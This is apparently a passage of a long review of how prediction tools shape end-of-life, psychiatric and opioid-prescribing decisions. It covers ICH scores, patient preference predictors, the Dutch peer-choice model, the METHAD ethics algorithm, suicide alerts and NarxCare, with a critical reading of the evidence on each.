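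In *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, Massad, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 12,426 patients treated in Florida between 2013 and 2022. They counted a change to comfort-only care as withdrawal.

| ICH score | Patients | Died in hospital | Treatment withdrawn | Treatment withdrawn within 48 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–2 | 8,630 | 5.6% | 12.7% | 2.4% |
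| 3–4 | 3,214 | 39.1% | 58.3% | 24.2% |
| 5–6 | 581 | 66.3% | 72.8% | 50.8% |

Physicians withdrew treatment from 73.1% of the patients who died in hospital. They withdrew it within two days from half of the patients with the highest scores, although American guidelines had long advised against limiting care before the second full day. High scores were about as strongly associated with early withdrawal in 2019–2022 as in 2015–2018.

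These figures show that a self-fulfilling prophecy is possible, but not that the score caused withdrawals. A patient with a high score has a severe haemorrhage, and a physician who had never heard of the score might be equally pessimistic. The registry also did not consistently record patients' earlier instructions or their families' wishes. Withdrawal was only slightly more common among patients with a recorded score than among those without one (27.3% compared with 24.7%). Even this comparison is doubtful, because about a tenth of the unscored patients had no record of whether treatment was withdrawn.

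The severity score was the strongest predictor of withdrawal, but the patient's region, insurance and race were also among the strongest. Some of these may reflect differences in what patients and families wanted, but they could also reflect local habits or unequal care.

It is harder to know how many of these patients would have recovered. Massad and colleagues cite a study in which 45% of more than 500 patients who received maximal treatment had a favourable outcome after a year. In another study they cite, more than 40% of survivors who were severely disabled a month after a haemorrhage had a favourable outcome by one year. Patients who receive full treatment are often healthier to begin with, so the 45% figure can't be applied to patients whose physicians withdrew treatment. The second study is better evidence that a patient's early condition can be misleading, but it covers only people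 who lived long enough for researchers to assess them.

*Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, a review of research on severe brain injury, also mentions individual patients who survived and recovered well after their physicians delayed withdrawing treatment to allow for organ donation. These cases show that some forecasts of a hopeless outcome are wrong, but not how many.

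*Burying our mistakes*, an article on prognosis after severe brain injury, cites evidence that physicians tend to be too pessimistic about these patients. It also reports that a physician's expectation of severe disability is one of the strongest predictors of withholding or withdrawing treatment. Oncologists tend to be too optimistic. An accurate forecast might therefore lead an oncologist to discuss death sooner and a neurologist to continue treatment longer. But a haemorrhage score derived from data on patients whose treatment physicians stopped early would support the neurologist's pessimism.

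Some pessimistic forecasts are right, however. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes a hospital that used several kinds of test after cardiac arrest and usually observed patients for at least seven days. Some patients continued to receive treatment despite poor test results and left hospital in a coma or without signs of awareness. Long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries among them. This is reassuring about a careful assessment after a week, but it is weak evidence about a short scale applied on the day a patient arrives.

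### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest safeguard is to wait. The Neurocritical Care Society recommends waiting at least 72 hours after a severe brain injury before deciding to withdraw treatment. The delay gives physicians more information about the patient and lets them record what happens when treatment continues. But some patients will spend those days receiving treatment they would not have wanted. A patient's clear earlier refusal is a reason to stop sooner, regardless of the forecast.

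Developers can also build scores from patients who received full treatment. *Prognostication after intracerebral hemorrhage*, a review, describes max-ICH as the first haemorrhage score built this way. Excluding patients whose care was limited early removes deaths that those limits may have caused, but it also removes many of the sickest patients, so the score may be too optimistic for them. The review adds that the bias in older scores is hard to measure, because physicians sometimes withdraw treatment from patients with a good forecast, and a poor forecast may be correct.

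Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, such as full support for two weeks. These models need data from comparable patients who received that treatment. If physicians almost never continue treatment for people with a score of 6, statistical adjustment cannot supply the missing outcomes. Massad and colleagues propose a trial in which hospitals start delaying withdrawal decisions at different, randomly chosen times. This could show how many more patients survive when physicians wait, and in what condition.

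In *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues surveyed 38 neurocritical care providers in September 2025 about using AI forecasts when deciding whether to withdraw treatment. Of these providers, 87% were worried about over-reliance on AI and 76% about errors in existing data or publications, but 65% thought AI tools could be helpful. The sample was small, and more than a third were residents. Because the survey asked about a possible use of AI, it does not show how these clinicians would act on a forecast.

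The benefit they chose most often, at 58%, was less variation in decisions. A shared forecast might well make hospitals' decisions more alike, but if the model was trained on records in which physicians often withdrew treatment early, it could do so by leading hospitals that now wait longer to withdraw it sooner.

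## Choices that turn on the patient's values

Physicians cannot learn from a forecast of death whether a patient would want to survive with a severe disability, and many patients in intensive care are too ill to tell them. Researchers have built or proposed tools to help with such decisions, but the tools address different questions.

A preference predictor estimates what a patient would want. A peer-choice model estimates what other physicians would do for the same kind of patient. An ethics algorithm applies moral principles to the case and recommends for or against treatment. For a woman on a ventilator after a cardiac arrest, a predictor might estimate a 40% chance that she would want to continue, while a peer-choice model estimates that 70% of intensivists would continue and an ethics algorithm rates continuing at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures measure different things, so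 they don't contradict each other. A physician would be wrong to read the 70% as the probability that continuing is right or that the woman would want it.

### The argument for preference predictors

When a patient cannot decide, physicians usually turn to a surrogate, most often a close relative. Under the standard called substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. The case for preference predictors starts from this standard:

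1. Treatment should follow what the patient would have wanted.
2. Relatives often misjudge what that is.
3. A model may judge it more accurately.
4. Physicians and relatives should therefore consult the model.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, an article on digital tools for such decisions, traces the idea of predicting a patient's treatment preferences to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with the first formal proposal, in 2014. They suggested surveying many people about the treatment they would want in various situations, then using characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want.

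In *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) describe interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Five opposed predictors because they thought decisions should serve the patient's best interests rather than follow the patient's preferences. The usual reply is that a person's preferences are strong evidence of what is good for her, so a predictor would be relevant under either standard.

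It is also unclear which preferences should count. A patient who was terrified of needles might have refused an intravenous drug that she needed and, on reflection, wanted. In Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of predictors accept that a tool should aim at her deeper values rather than the choice she would have made. This seems right, but it makes a predictor harder to test, because researchers can check predictions against questionnaire answers but have no comparable record of a patient's deeper values.

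### How well relatives know the patient's wishes

There is good evidence that relatives often misjudge what treatment a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates separately guessed the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not help. Several studies found that physicians were even less accurate. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports a median accuracy of 71% for surrogates, with a range of 33% to 100%.

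One reason may be that people assume their relatives are like them. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants tended to predict that their partner would decide much as they had.

People also overestimate how well they know their partner's wishes about medical treatment. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over whose partners had completed the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Those who felt confident were somewhat more accurate than those who didn't.

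Only 8.4% were wrong about whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment after an accident, stroke or heart attack that would probably leave them unable to make decisions again. Counting those who had no idea, 81.3% gave the right answer. But 94.6% of the respondents would refuse the treatment, so guessing "refuse" for everybody would have been right more often than their partners were.

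All these studies used hypothetical situations. A man who declines resuscitation on a questionnaire might feel differently in hospital. If his wife predicted that he would want treatment, her answer would be counted as wrong, though she may be right about what he would want once he was ill. But relatives at a real bedside are frightened and tired, and may predict less accurately than they do in surveys. The second premise is well supported as a claim about matching people's stated preferences, which is all researchers have been able to measure.

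### Whether a model can do better

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple model that predicted a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The model was based on surveys of the American public and used no information about the patient except her prognosis. It was right in 78.5% of cases, compared with 78.4% for patients' families acting as surrogates in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier than average, since surrogates did about ten points better on them than in the full set of studies.

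The first predictor to use machine learning came much later. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans to predict whether each would want resuscitation. One model used demographic data, another used data that hospitals are likely to hold, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

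Among the 667 people in the study of Swiss couples, which drew on the same survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time, so the machine learning added only about seven points to the accuracy. Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although resuscitating someone who would have refused is a very different wrong from letting someone die who wanted to live.

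### A predictor built from the patient's own words

Some critics would object to a model that predicts a patient's choices even if it were highly accurate. If a tool predicts from a woman's age and religion that she would refuse dialysis, it has not used any of her own reasons. The critics argue that this fails to respect the autonomous person she used to be.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different kind of predictor in response. Developers would further train a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, health records, social media posts and interviews. The physician or family could then ask it what the patient would want in her present situation. As of April 2026, the proposal's supporters were still working on a detailed prototype.

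Critics doubt that such a model would reflect the patient. People present a flattering version of themselves online, and small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that people also give polished answers when they discuss future care with a doctor, and that developers could use other sources and test how best to word the questions. A more serious worry is that the model will fill gaps in the patient's material with the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that depends on how developers do the extra training. They may be right, but nobody has yet shown that developers can solve it.

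Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents this worry as a dilemma. If the patient's writings show what she would want, her family should read them directly, and if they don't, the model's answer is a guess based on what other people think. Worse, the answer may sound equally personal either way. Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and context.

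An example from Earp and colleagues illustrates the difference between a personalised predictor and a search tool. A man named John wrote in an email that he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke. A personalised predictor might cite this email as a reason for its answer. With the search tool, John's family would see the email itself, notice that he wrote it in 1990, and decide how much it still mattered.

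The dilemma doesn't quite cover every case. A patient may have left hundreds of remarks about independence, pain and religion, none of which settles the question, and a model might combine them better than a tired relative could. But the family would have no good way to check how the model combined them. For a decision about someone's life, the search tool seems the safer design, though its selection of statements could still influence the family.

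Supporters also point to an experiment in which language models imitated 1,052 people after two-hour interviews. Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor with similar accuracy, 85%, would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% is the models' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the models would have matched about 68% of all answers (0.85 × 0.80), which is no better than surrogates usually do. The interviews were also not about medical care. Marchegiani adds that the models were given the interview transcript to work from, which would be difficult to do with years of emails.

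### From accuracy to consultation

Relatives should not necessarily defer to a predictor, even if it is slightly more accurate than they are. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, a predictor is right for 71 of 100 patients, relatives are right for 68, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor right | 48 | 23 |
| Predictor wrong | 20 | 9 |

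The predictor and the relative disagree about 43 of every 100 patients, and the predictor is right about 23 of those, barely better than chance. Always siding with the predictor would therefore be right for only three more patients than always siding with the relative. The predictor is more useful when it agrees with the relative, because they are then right for 48 of 57 patients, or 84%. In reality, their errors probably overlap, since both will tend to be wrong about people with unusual wishes, so they would be right less often than this when they agree.

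A tool that predicts patients' preferences could therefore be worth consulting as a second opinion and would be most valuable for patients who have no relatives. Critics fear that families will find it hard to go against a prediction or will feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues answer that families could decline to use the tool and that people would remain responsible for the decision. This helps, but relatives who have already seen a prediction such as "71% likely to refuse" cannot easily forget it.

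Others say that hospitals should put the money into advance directives, documents in which people record their wishes while they are well. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of such efforts have had limited success and that having plans in place has not reliably improved care. Even known wishes may not reach the people who need them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time. This finding supports the critics as much as it supports Earp and colleagues, because a hospital that loses track of what patients have told it could do much better by keeping accurate records, without having to predict anyone's preferences.

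Patients seem fairly open to predictors. Refolo and colleagues report that 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want one used if they lost the ability to decide, and 15.2% would not. But respondents preferred their surrogate's prediction when it conflicted with the predictor's. If a patient who feels this way has her husband as her surrogate, following the predictor over his judgement would violate one of her wishes in order to satisfy another.

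### What Dutch colleagues would do

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) modelled physicians' choices rather than predicting the patient's wishes. Intensivists at two Amsterdam hospitals first listed the criteria they thought influenced decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Then 36 physicians (26 intensivists and 10 fellows training in intensive care) each considered 25 fictional patients and chose whether to continue each patient's treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it.

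The researchers used these 900 choices to estimate how much each of 12 criteria mattered. The resulting model gives every option a score, with withdrawal fixed at 0, and converts the scores into percentages:

share choosing an option = exp(score of that option) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all three options

Consider a 70-year-old whose condition is deteriorating. He had a frailty score of 3–4 on admission and a life expectancy of one to five years before he fell ill. His physicians expect him to leave intensive care with moderate lung impairment and class III heart failure, meaning that he will be comfortable at rest but breathless or exhausted after slight activity. They expect no other significant impairments, his suffering is limited, and he might find his future disabilities acceptable. The published coefficients give these scores, with totals calculated before rounding:

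| | Continue | One-week trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | 7.28 | 3.55 |
| Age 70 | −3.70 | −1.94 |
| Frailty 3–4 | −1.08 | −0.32 |
| Earlier life expectancy of 1–5 years | +0.49 | +0.34 |
| Class III heart failure | −1.70 | −0.44 |
| Moderate lung impairment | −1.33 | −0.40 |
| Total | −0.04 | 0.80 |

The exponentials are 0.96 for continuing, 2.22 for a trial and 1 for withdrawal, for a total of 4.18. So the model estimates that 23% of colleagues would continue, 53% would choose a trial and 24% would withdraw.

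If the patient would most likely find his future disabilities unacceptable, the score for continuing falls by 3.28 and the score for a trial falls by 1.94. The estimates become 3% for continuing, 24% for a trial and 74% for withdrawal.

That single item about the patient's values has changed the majority view. If he is unconscious, it will usually come from his relatives, who may misjudge his values. The Dutch tool therefore requires as input the same information that preference predictors try to estimate, and its percentages do not show how uncertain that input is.

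The percentages may also suggest more precision than the model has. They are the model's estimates, not the results of a poll of 100 colleagues about this man. On average (geometric mean), the model assigned a probability of about 45% to the option a participant chose, compared with 33% for guessing. It also assumes that each step up in a criterion has the same effect, but tests in a supplement by Thoral and colleagues show that this is not true for age, life expectancy, or lung and kidney impairment.

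The result also depends on which physicians count as colleagues. Thoral et al. published separate coefficients for intensivists and fellows. For the original version of this patient, the intensivists' model gives 34% for withdrawal and 45% for a trial, while the fellows' model gives 4% and 83%. The fellows' estimates are very uncertain because there were only ten fellows, but the two groups' choices differed significantly overall.

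### Whether a majority is a reason

When many people independently judge a fact, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. In the Dutch experiment, every participant saw the same facts about each patient, so disagreement came largely from how participants weighed those facts. If 74% of intensivists would withdraw treatment, this shows how they weigh age, disability and the patient's wishes, but not whether they weigh them correctly.

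If the original patient were 85 instead of 70, with everything else unchanged, the estimated share of physicians choosing withdrawal would rise from 24% to 50%. A physician who thinks age should not count once frailty and expected recovery are known has no reason to change her mind because her colleagues count it. Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the model cannot explain why its criteria matter to physicians, and that it may reinforce majority opinions.

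Physicians still have reasons to consider what their colleagues would do. Many medical societies and laws use the profession's own standard to decide whether treatment is futile, so a physician who departs from common practice may need to explain why. Patients can also fairly complain if their survival depends on who is on duty. But a tool that made intensivists' decisions more uniform could also be unfair, because those decisions might then differ more consistently from what patients would want. Thoral and colleagues cite similar experiments in which the general public was more willing to withdraw treatment than physicians and nurses were.

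The tool may be most useful when it shows that colleagues are divided. A physician who feels sure about withdrawing treatment from the 70-year-old would learn that about three quarters of her colleagues would probably not withdraw it yet, which is a good reason to discuss the case with some of them.

The study did not test the tool's effect on decisions, so it is unknown whether physicians would use it this way. In the earlier sepsis experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, seeing other doctors' doses did not significantly change what physicians prescribed. A percentage may have more influence on a moral decision, because physicians have less other guidance, or it may have less, because they feel the decision is their own.

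### METHAD and the weighing of principles

An ethics algorithm recommends what ought to happen. Meier, Hein and colleagues built METHAD, a prototype they describe in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). It draws on Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles of medical ethics: beneficence (helping the patient), non-maleficence (not harming her), respect for autonomy, and justice. The developers left out justice because there is no agreed theory of how to distribute medical resources fairly.

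The user answers about 20 questions, such as how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life, how likely side effects are, whether she can make decisions and what she prefers. METHAD represents the answers and the principles as points in a network. Each point repeatedly passes its value to others through weighted connections until the values settle. The output runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

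METHAD learned its weights from 69 cases, mostly taken from ethics casebooks and similar collections. Where a source gave no preferred solution, the developers' ethics team supplied one. On cases kept out of training, the program matched the preferred solution 75% of the time. This figure is rough because each round of testing used only about 23 cases. Like the expert ratings of sepsis treatments, it also measures only agreement with particular experts.

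METHAD made mistakes when competent patients refused highly beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who decline blood transfusions. Its output for treating them against their will was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than it should have been. In most of its training cases, a large benefit with little risk had been a good reason to treat, so it had learned to give the benefit more weight than the refusal. The developers reduced the problem by adding more cases in which autonomy was decisive.

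This repair may not be enough. Most ethicists and many legal systems treat a competent adult's refusal as decisive, however great the benefit of treatment. A network of weights can imitate that rule in the cases it has seen, but in a new case a large enough benefit might still outweigh the refusal. It would be safer to program the rule directly and use the weights only for cases it does not cover. Lukas Meier told Relias Media that the team had not aimed to develop a product that would replace human decisions (*Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*).

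People may resist moral advice from software even when they agree with it. *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds* (Shryock, 2025) describes a University of Kent study in which participants preferred human advisers on ethical dilemmas even when an AI gave identical advice. Those who agreed with the AI still expected to disagree with it in future. The participants were members of the public, so the result does not conflict with internists' equal ratings of AI and human consultation advice, but it suggests that acceptance of clinical advice may not carry over to moral advice.

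### What German physicians think

The best evidence on physicians' views comes from *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany. The physicians read a short description of an AI preference predictor, then gave their opinions of it and of clinical ethics consultation, in which trained advisers help staff and families discuss a difficult case.

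Physicians were hesitant about the predictor but did not reject it outright. More than 70% fully agreed that they would want to be able to retrace how it reached its conclusion. In written comments, 146 worried that it would dehumanise decisions, 55 that physicians would rely on it too much, and 46 that its predictions would be wrong. One wrote, "Irrational decisions are sometimes also legitimate, but are not considered here." Another feared discrimination against disabled people, because healthy people often can't imagine living with disabilities that disabled people find tolerable.

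They viewed ethics consultation much more favourably. Of the 81.8% whose hospitals offered it, 59.3% had used it, and 91.8% of those without access saw a need for it. The comparison somewhat favours consultation, because most of these physicians had a consultation service at their hospital but knew the predictor only from a description. The researchers also recruited participants through an online panel, which may have attracted physicians unusually comfortable with technology, so physicians in general may be more sceptical of the predictor.

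The benefit of a predictor that physicians mentioned most often, in 122 comments, was faster decisions. But one participant valued ethics consultation because it makes staff and relatives stop and ask whether what they are doing is good and whether the patient would want it. A hospital that used a predictor to save time might lose that discussion. It could instead bring the prediction to the meeting, which would save little time but might give the family a prediction they can usefully challenge.

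## Risk scores in psychiatry and opioid prescribing

Psychiatric patients and people with chronic pain can usually say what they want, unlike many patients in intensive care. But a risk score may give a physician a reason to act against their wishes, for example by keeping them in hospital, monitoring them more closely or refusing them a painkiller. These scores predict suicide attempts and overdoses, which are rare even among patients whom physicians consider vulnerable, so most of the flags will be false positives.

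### Why rare outcomes produce false alarms

Suppose 10,000 patients visit a clinic and 50 of them will later attempt suicide. A tool flags 80% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 498 | 538 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,452 | 9,462 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 538 flags are correct, or 7.4%. The tool is still informative, because a flagged patient is about 15 times as likely to attempt suicide as the average patient. Most flags are wrong because 9,950 of the 10,000 patients will not attempt suicide, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of them, or about 498 people. If 500 of the 10,000 were going to attempt suicide, the same tool would be right in 400 of 875 flags, or 46%. To make half of the flags correct at the original rate, developers would have to reduce the share of these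 patients wrongly flagged from 5% to 0.4% without missing any more of the patients who will attempt suicide.

A 7.4% risk can justify some actions and not others. By the threshold used earlier for sepsis alerts, acting on a flag is worthwhile if the benefit to a patient who would attempt suicide is more than about 12 times the harm to one who would not. Asking a few questions about suicidal thoughts easily meets this test. Detaining all 538 people the tool flagged would mean detaining 498 who were not going to attempt suicide, and the tool would still have missed ten who were. If none of the 538 then attempted suicide, the hospital might not notice the mistake, because every detention would appear to have worked.

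Overdoses can be even rarer. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, which describes a planned test of an overdose alert in Florida, reports a rate of 0.3% among 130,136 adults with opioid prescriptions. At that rate, fewer than one in 20 flags from a tool with the error rates above would be correct.

A score can also miss most of the people it is meant to find. Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’* describes an outside evaluation of the opioid risk score from Epic, a supplier of electronic records. The score flagged only 185 of 2,362 patients who had an overdose or a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The article also reports a 99.7% success rate in identifying low-risk patients, but a tool that called everyone low risk would do about as well. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* adds that physicians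 should expect about one in ten flagged patients to have an overdose or be diagnosed with the disorder.

### Suicide alerts at Vanderbilt

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two ways of showing clinicians a suicide risk flag. The study took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in neurology clinics that did not screen every patient for suicide risk. When a patient checked in, a model used diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographic data to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. It flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits where the estimated risk was at least 2%.

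The researchers randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alerts. The clinician saw either a pop-up window that interrupted them or a line in the patient's summary panel that read "elevated suicide risk score", which they could ignore or open.

| | Pop-up | Passive line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to screen | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

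Clinicians who chose to screen assessed the patient's suicide risk in person, with a standard questionnaire or another method. The researchers found no psychiatric admissions, emergency visits for mental illness or recorded episodes of suicidal thoughts within 30 days in either group. Screening therefore led to nothing more coercive, but the trial shows little about what clinicians would do when screening reveals a patient in danger.

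Clinicians recorded no assessment in 58 of the 121 visits where they had chosen to screen after a pop-up. They may have run out of time, or asked the questions without recording the answers. Even the documented rate of 22% was nearly three times the 8% that Walsh and colleagues found among similar patients a year earlier. The passive line seems to have had no effect, though the trial had no group without an alert to confirm this.

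The patients' average predicted risk was just over 3%, so if the predictions were accurate, there would have been about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found none. They relied on medical records, which would miss attempts that patients concealed or other hospitals treated, but the model probably overestimated risk in these clinics. Screening is unlikely to explain the difference, because clinicians chose it in only 133 visits. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, had studied predictions for 77,973 patients and warned that accuracy varied between settings, so hospitals would need to recalibrate such models before using them in new settings.

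The Vanderbilt trial was too small to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger test of a suicide risk model among behavioural health patients in three American health systems. If clinicians there confirm that patients are at risk, they may refer them to outpatient services, an emergency department or a hospital ward. A score could therefore lead much more directly to admission than it did in the neurology clinics.

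### Advice on antidepressants

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how clinicians respond when a tool recommends a psychiatric treatment. In the experiment, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, read 17 scenarios about fictional patients with depression. They chose an antidepressant without help in five scenarios. In the other 12, they saw a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model, and four of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

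Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's score was the rating of the drug she chose.

| Advice | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.357 |
| Right recommendation | 0.384 |
| Wrong recommendation | 0.299 |

Clinicians averaged 0.356 over the 12 scenarios with advice, almost exactly their score without it, whereas copying every recommendation would have scored 0.667. Correct recommendations did not significantly improve their choices, and incorrect ones made them significantly worse. When the recommendations were correct, clinicians averaged 0.384, so at most 38% of their choices were top-rated drugs, and they must have rejected or overlooked most of the good advice.

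The recommendations came with no explanation, with an uninformative statement that they were based on diagnostic codes, with four features of the patient's history, or with rules of thumb such as favouring sedating drugs for insomnia. None of these protected clinicians from wrong advice. The list of features may have made matters worse, since clinicians who saw it with a wrong recommendation scored only 0.262.

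Clinicians who were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Yet clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful. As in the sepsis experiments, clinicians' opinions of the advice poorly predicted whether they used it.

The experiment probably understates how much a good tool could help. Jacobs and colleagues labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn to trust one that did well. The clinicians also scored low without advice, which suggests that they and the five specialists disagreed considerably about antidepressants, so some may have had defensible reasons for rejecting a "right" answer.

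Newer psychiatric studies have mostly measured opinions. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, psychiatrists rated summaries and treatment recommendations for patients with depression and preferred support from a human. The trial by Kim and colleagues, which included a depression scenario, also asked about trust and confidence. Neither study shows how psychiatrists would treat a real patient after receiving an algorithm's advice.

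### Involuntary admission

No published experiment appears to have tested whether psychiatrists become more likely to detain someone after seeing an algorithm's assessment. There also seems to be no good survey of their views on using algorithms for this purpose. The available research covers how psychiatrists decide without a tool and whether a model can reproduce their decisions.

The decision to detain a patient seems to depend partly on who makes it. The review *Beyond Patient Characteristics* describes an American study in which clinicians' record of detentions over the previous three months predicted their general inclination to detain. In a Chinese survey, one-third of psychiatrists admitted they had committed patients because of pressure from the family. Experience may matter less. *Identifying psychiatrist characteristics associated with likelihood of recommending involuntary hospitalization*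 (Lavie, Lee and Jacobson, 2026) tested 246 American psychiatrists and trainees on fictional cases and found no association between years of experience and the likelihood of admitting a patient involuntarily.

This variation is a reason to want a more consistent method, but a model trained on past decisions would be a poor choice. *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry* used models to predict which of 25,584 admissions in the Swiss canton of Vaud were involuntary. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy for involuntary and voluntary admissions, was 68% to 72%, against 50% for guessing. The simplest model used only three facts: whether the patient had been aggressive, who had made the referral, and the patient's main diagnosis.

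These models were trained on clinicians' past decisions to detain patients, and the patients detained may not be the ones who would have come to harm at home. If clinicians usually detain people brought in by the police, a model will predict detention for the next person the police bring in, whether or not that person needs it. A psychiatrist who treated the prediction as advice would be following local habit, much like a physician who withdrew life support because a model predicted that colleagues would withdraw it.

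*Algorithmic Assessments in Deciding on Voluntary, Assisted or Involuntary Psychiatric Treatment* describes a tool that applies the requirements of South Africa's Mental Health Care Act to help clinicians decide whether to provide treatment and, if so, whether it should be voluntary, assisted or involuntary. The study found the tool valid and reliable, but called for randomised trials to test whether it works better than standard assessment. Such a tool seems safer than one that imitates past detentions, because a clinician can check its answer against the law. The clinician would still have to judge how dangerous the patient's situation is.

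### NarxCare and the refusal of painkillers

Opioid risk scores are already in routine use in the United States. The best known is NarxCare, made by Bamboo Health, which uses state databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs. According to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, 52 of the 54 American programmes that run these databases have adopted it. Prescribers see separate Narx Scores for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, along with an Overdose Risk Score from 0 to 999 that reflects factors such as the patient's doses and number of prescribers and pharmacies.

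Some patients say they were denied treatment because of these scores. KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication* describes a hospital visit in Indiana in August 2022 by Elizabeth Amirault, who has chronic pain. She recalled a nurse practitioner saying, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics." She believes her operations and her many doctors counted against her. A *WIRED* report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes a woman called Kathryn whose medical practice dropped her as a patient after she received a high NarxCare score. The only other physician she saw was her psychiatrist, and she took a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, for post-traumatic stress disorder.

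Benzodiazepines increase the risk of overdose when people take them with opioids, so Kathryn's score may have reflected a real danger. But a prediction of overdose does not show that refusing treatment would prevent one. A patient who loses a prescription may go into withdrawal or buy drugs illegally, and either could put them in more danger.

Bamboo Health told KFF Health News that its tools should never replace physicians' decisions and that it continues to validate the overdose score. However, McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*, found that marketing material described the score as only for "raising awareness", while user guides recommended specific actions for specific score ranges. The CDC (2022), the US public health agency, warned clinicians in its opioid guideline to take care not to use data from the prescription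 databases in ways that harm patients.

Pain News Network reports that a policy group petitioned the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2023 to take NarxCare off the market. The FDA refused on procedural grounds, but according to Inside Health Policy, it said it would investigate.

### The accuracy of the overdose score

Bamboo Health defends NarxCare partly by citing a study that compared Narx Scores with a World Health Organization questionnaire on substance use. It quotes the study's conclusion that the scores could serve as an "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener" (Bamboo Health, 2021). The review *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* describes the agreement between the scores and the questionnaire as only fair. The study did not test whether the scores predict overdoses.

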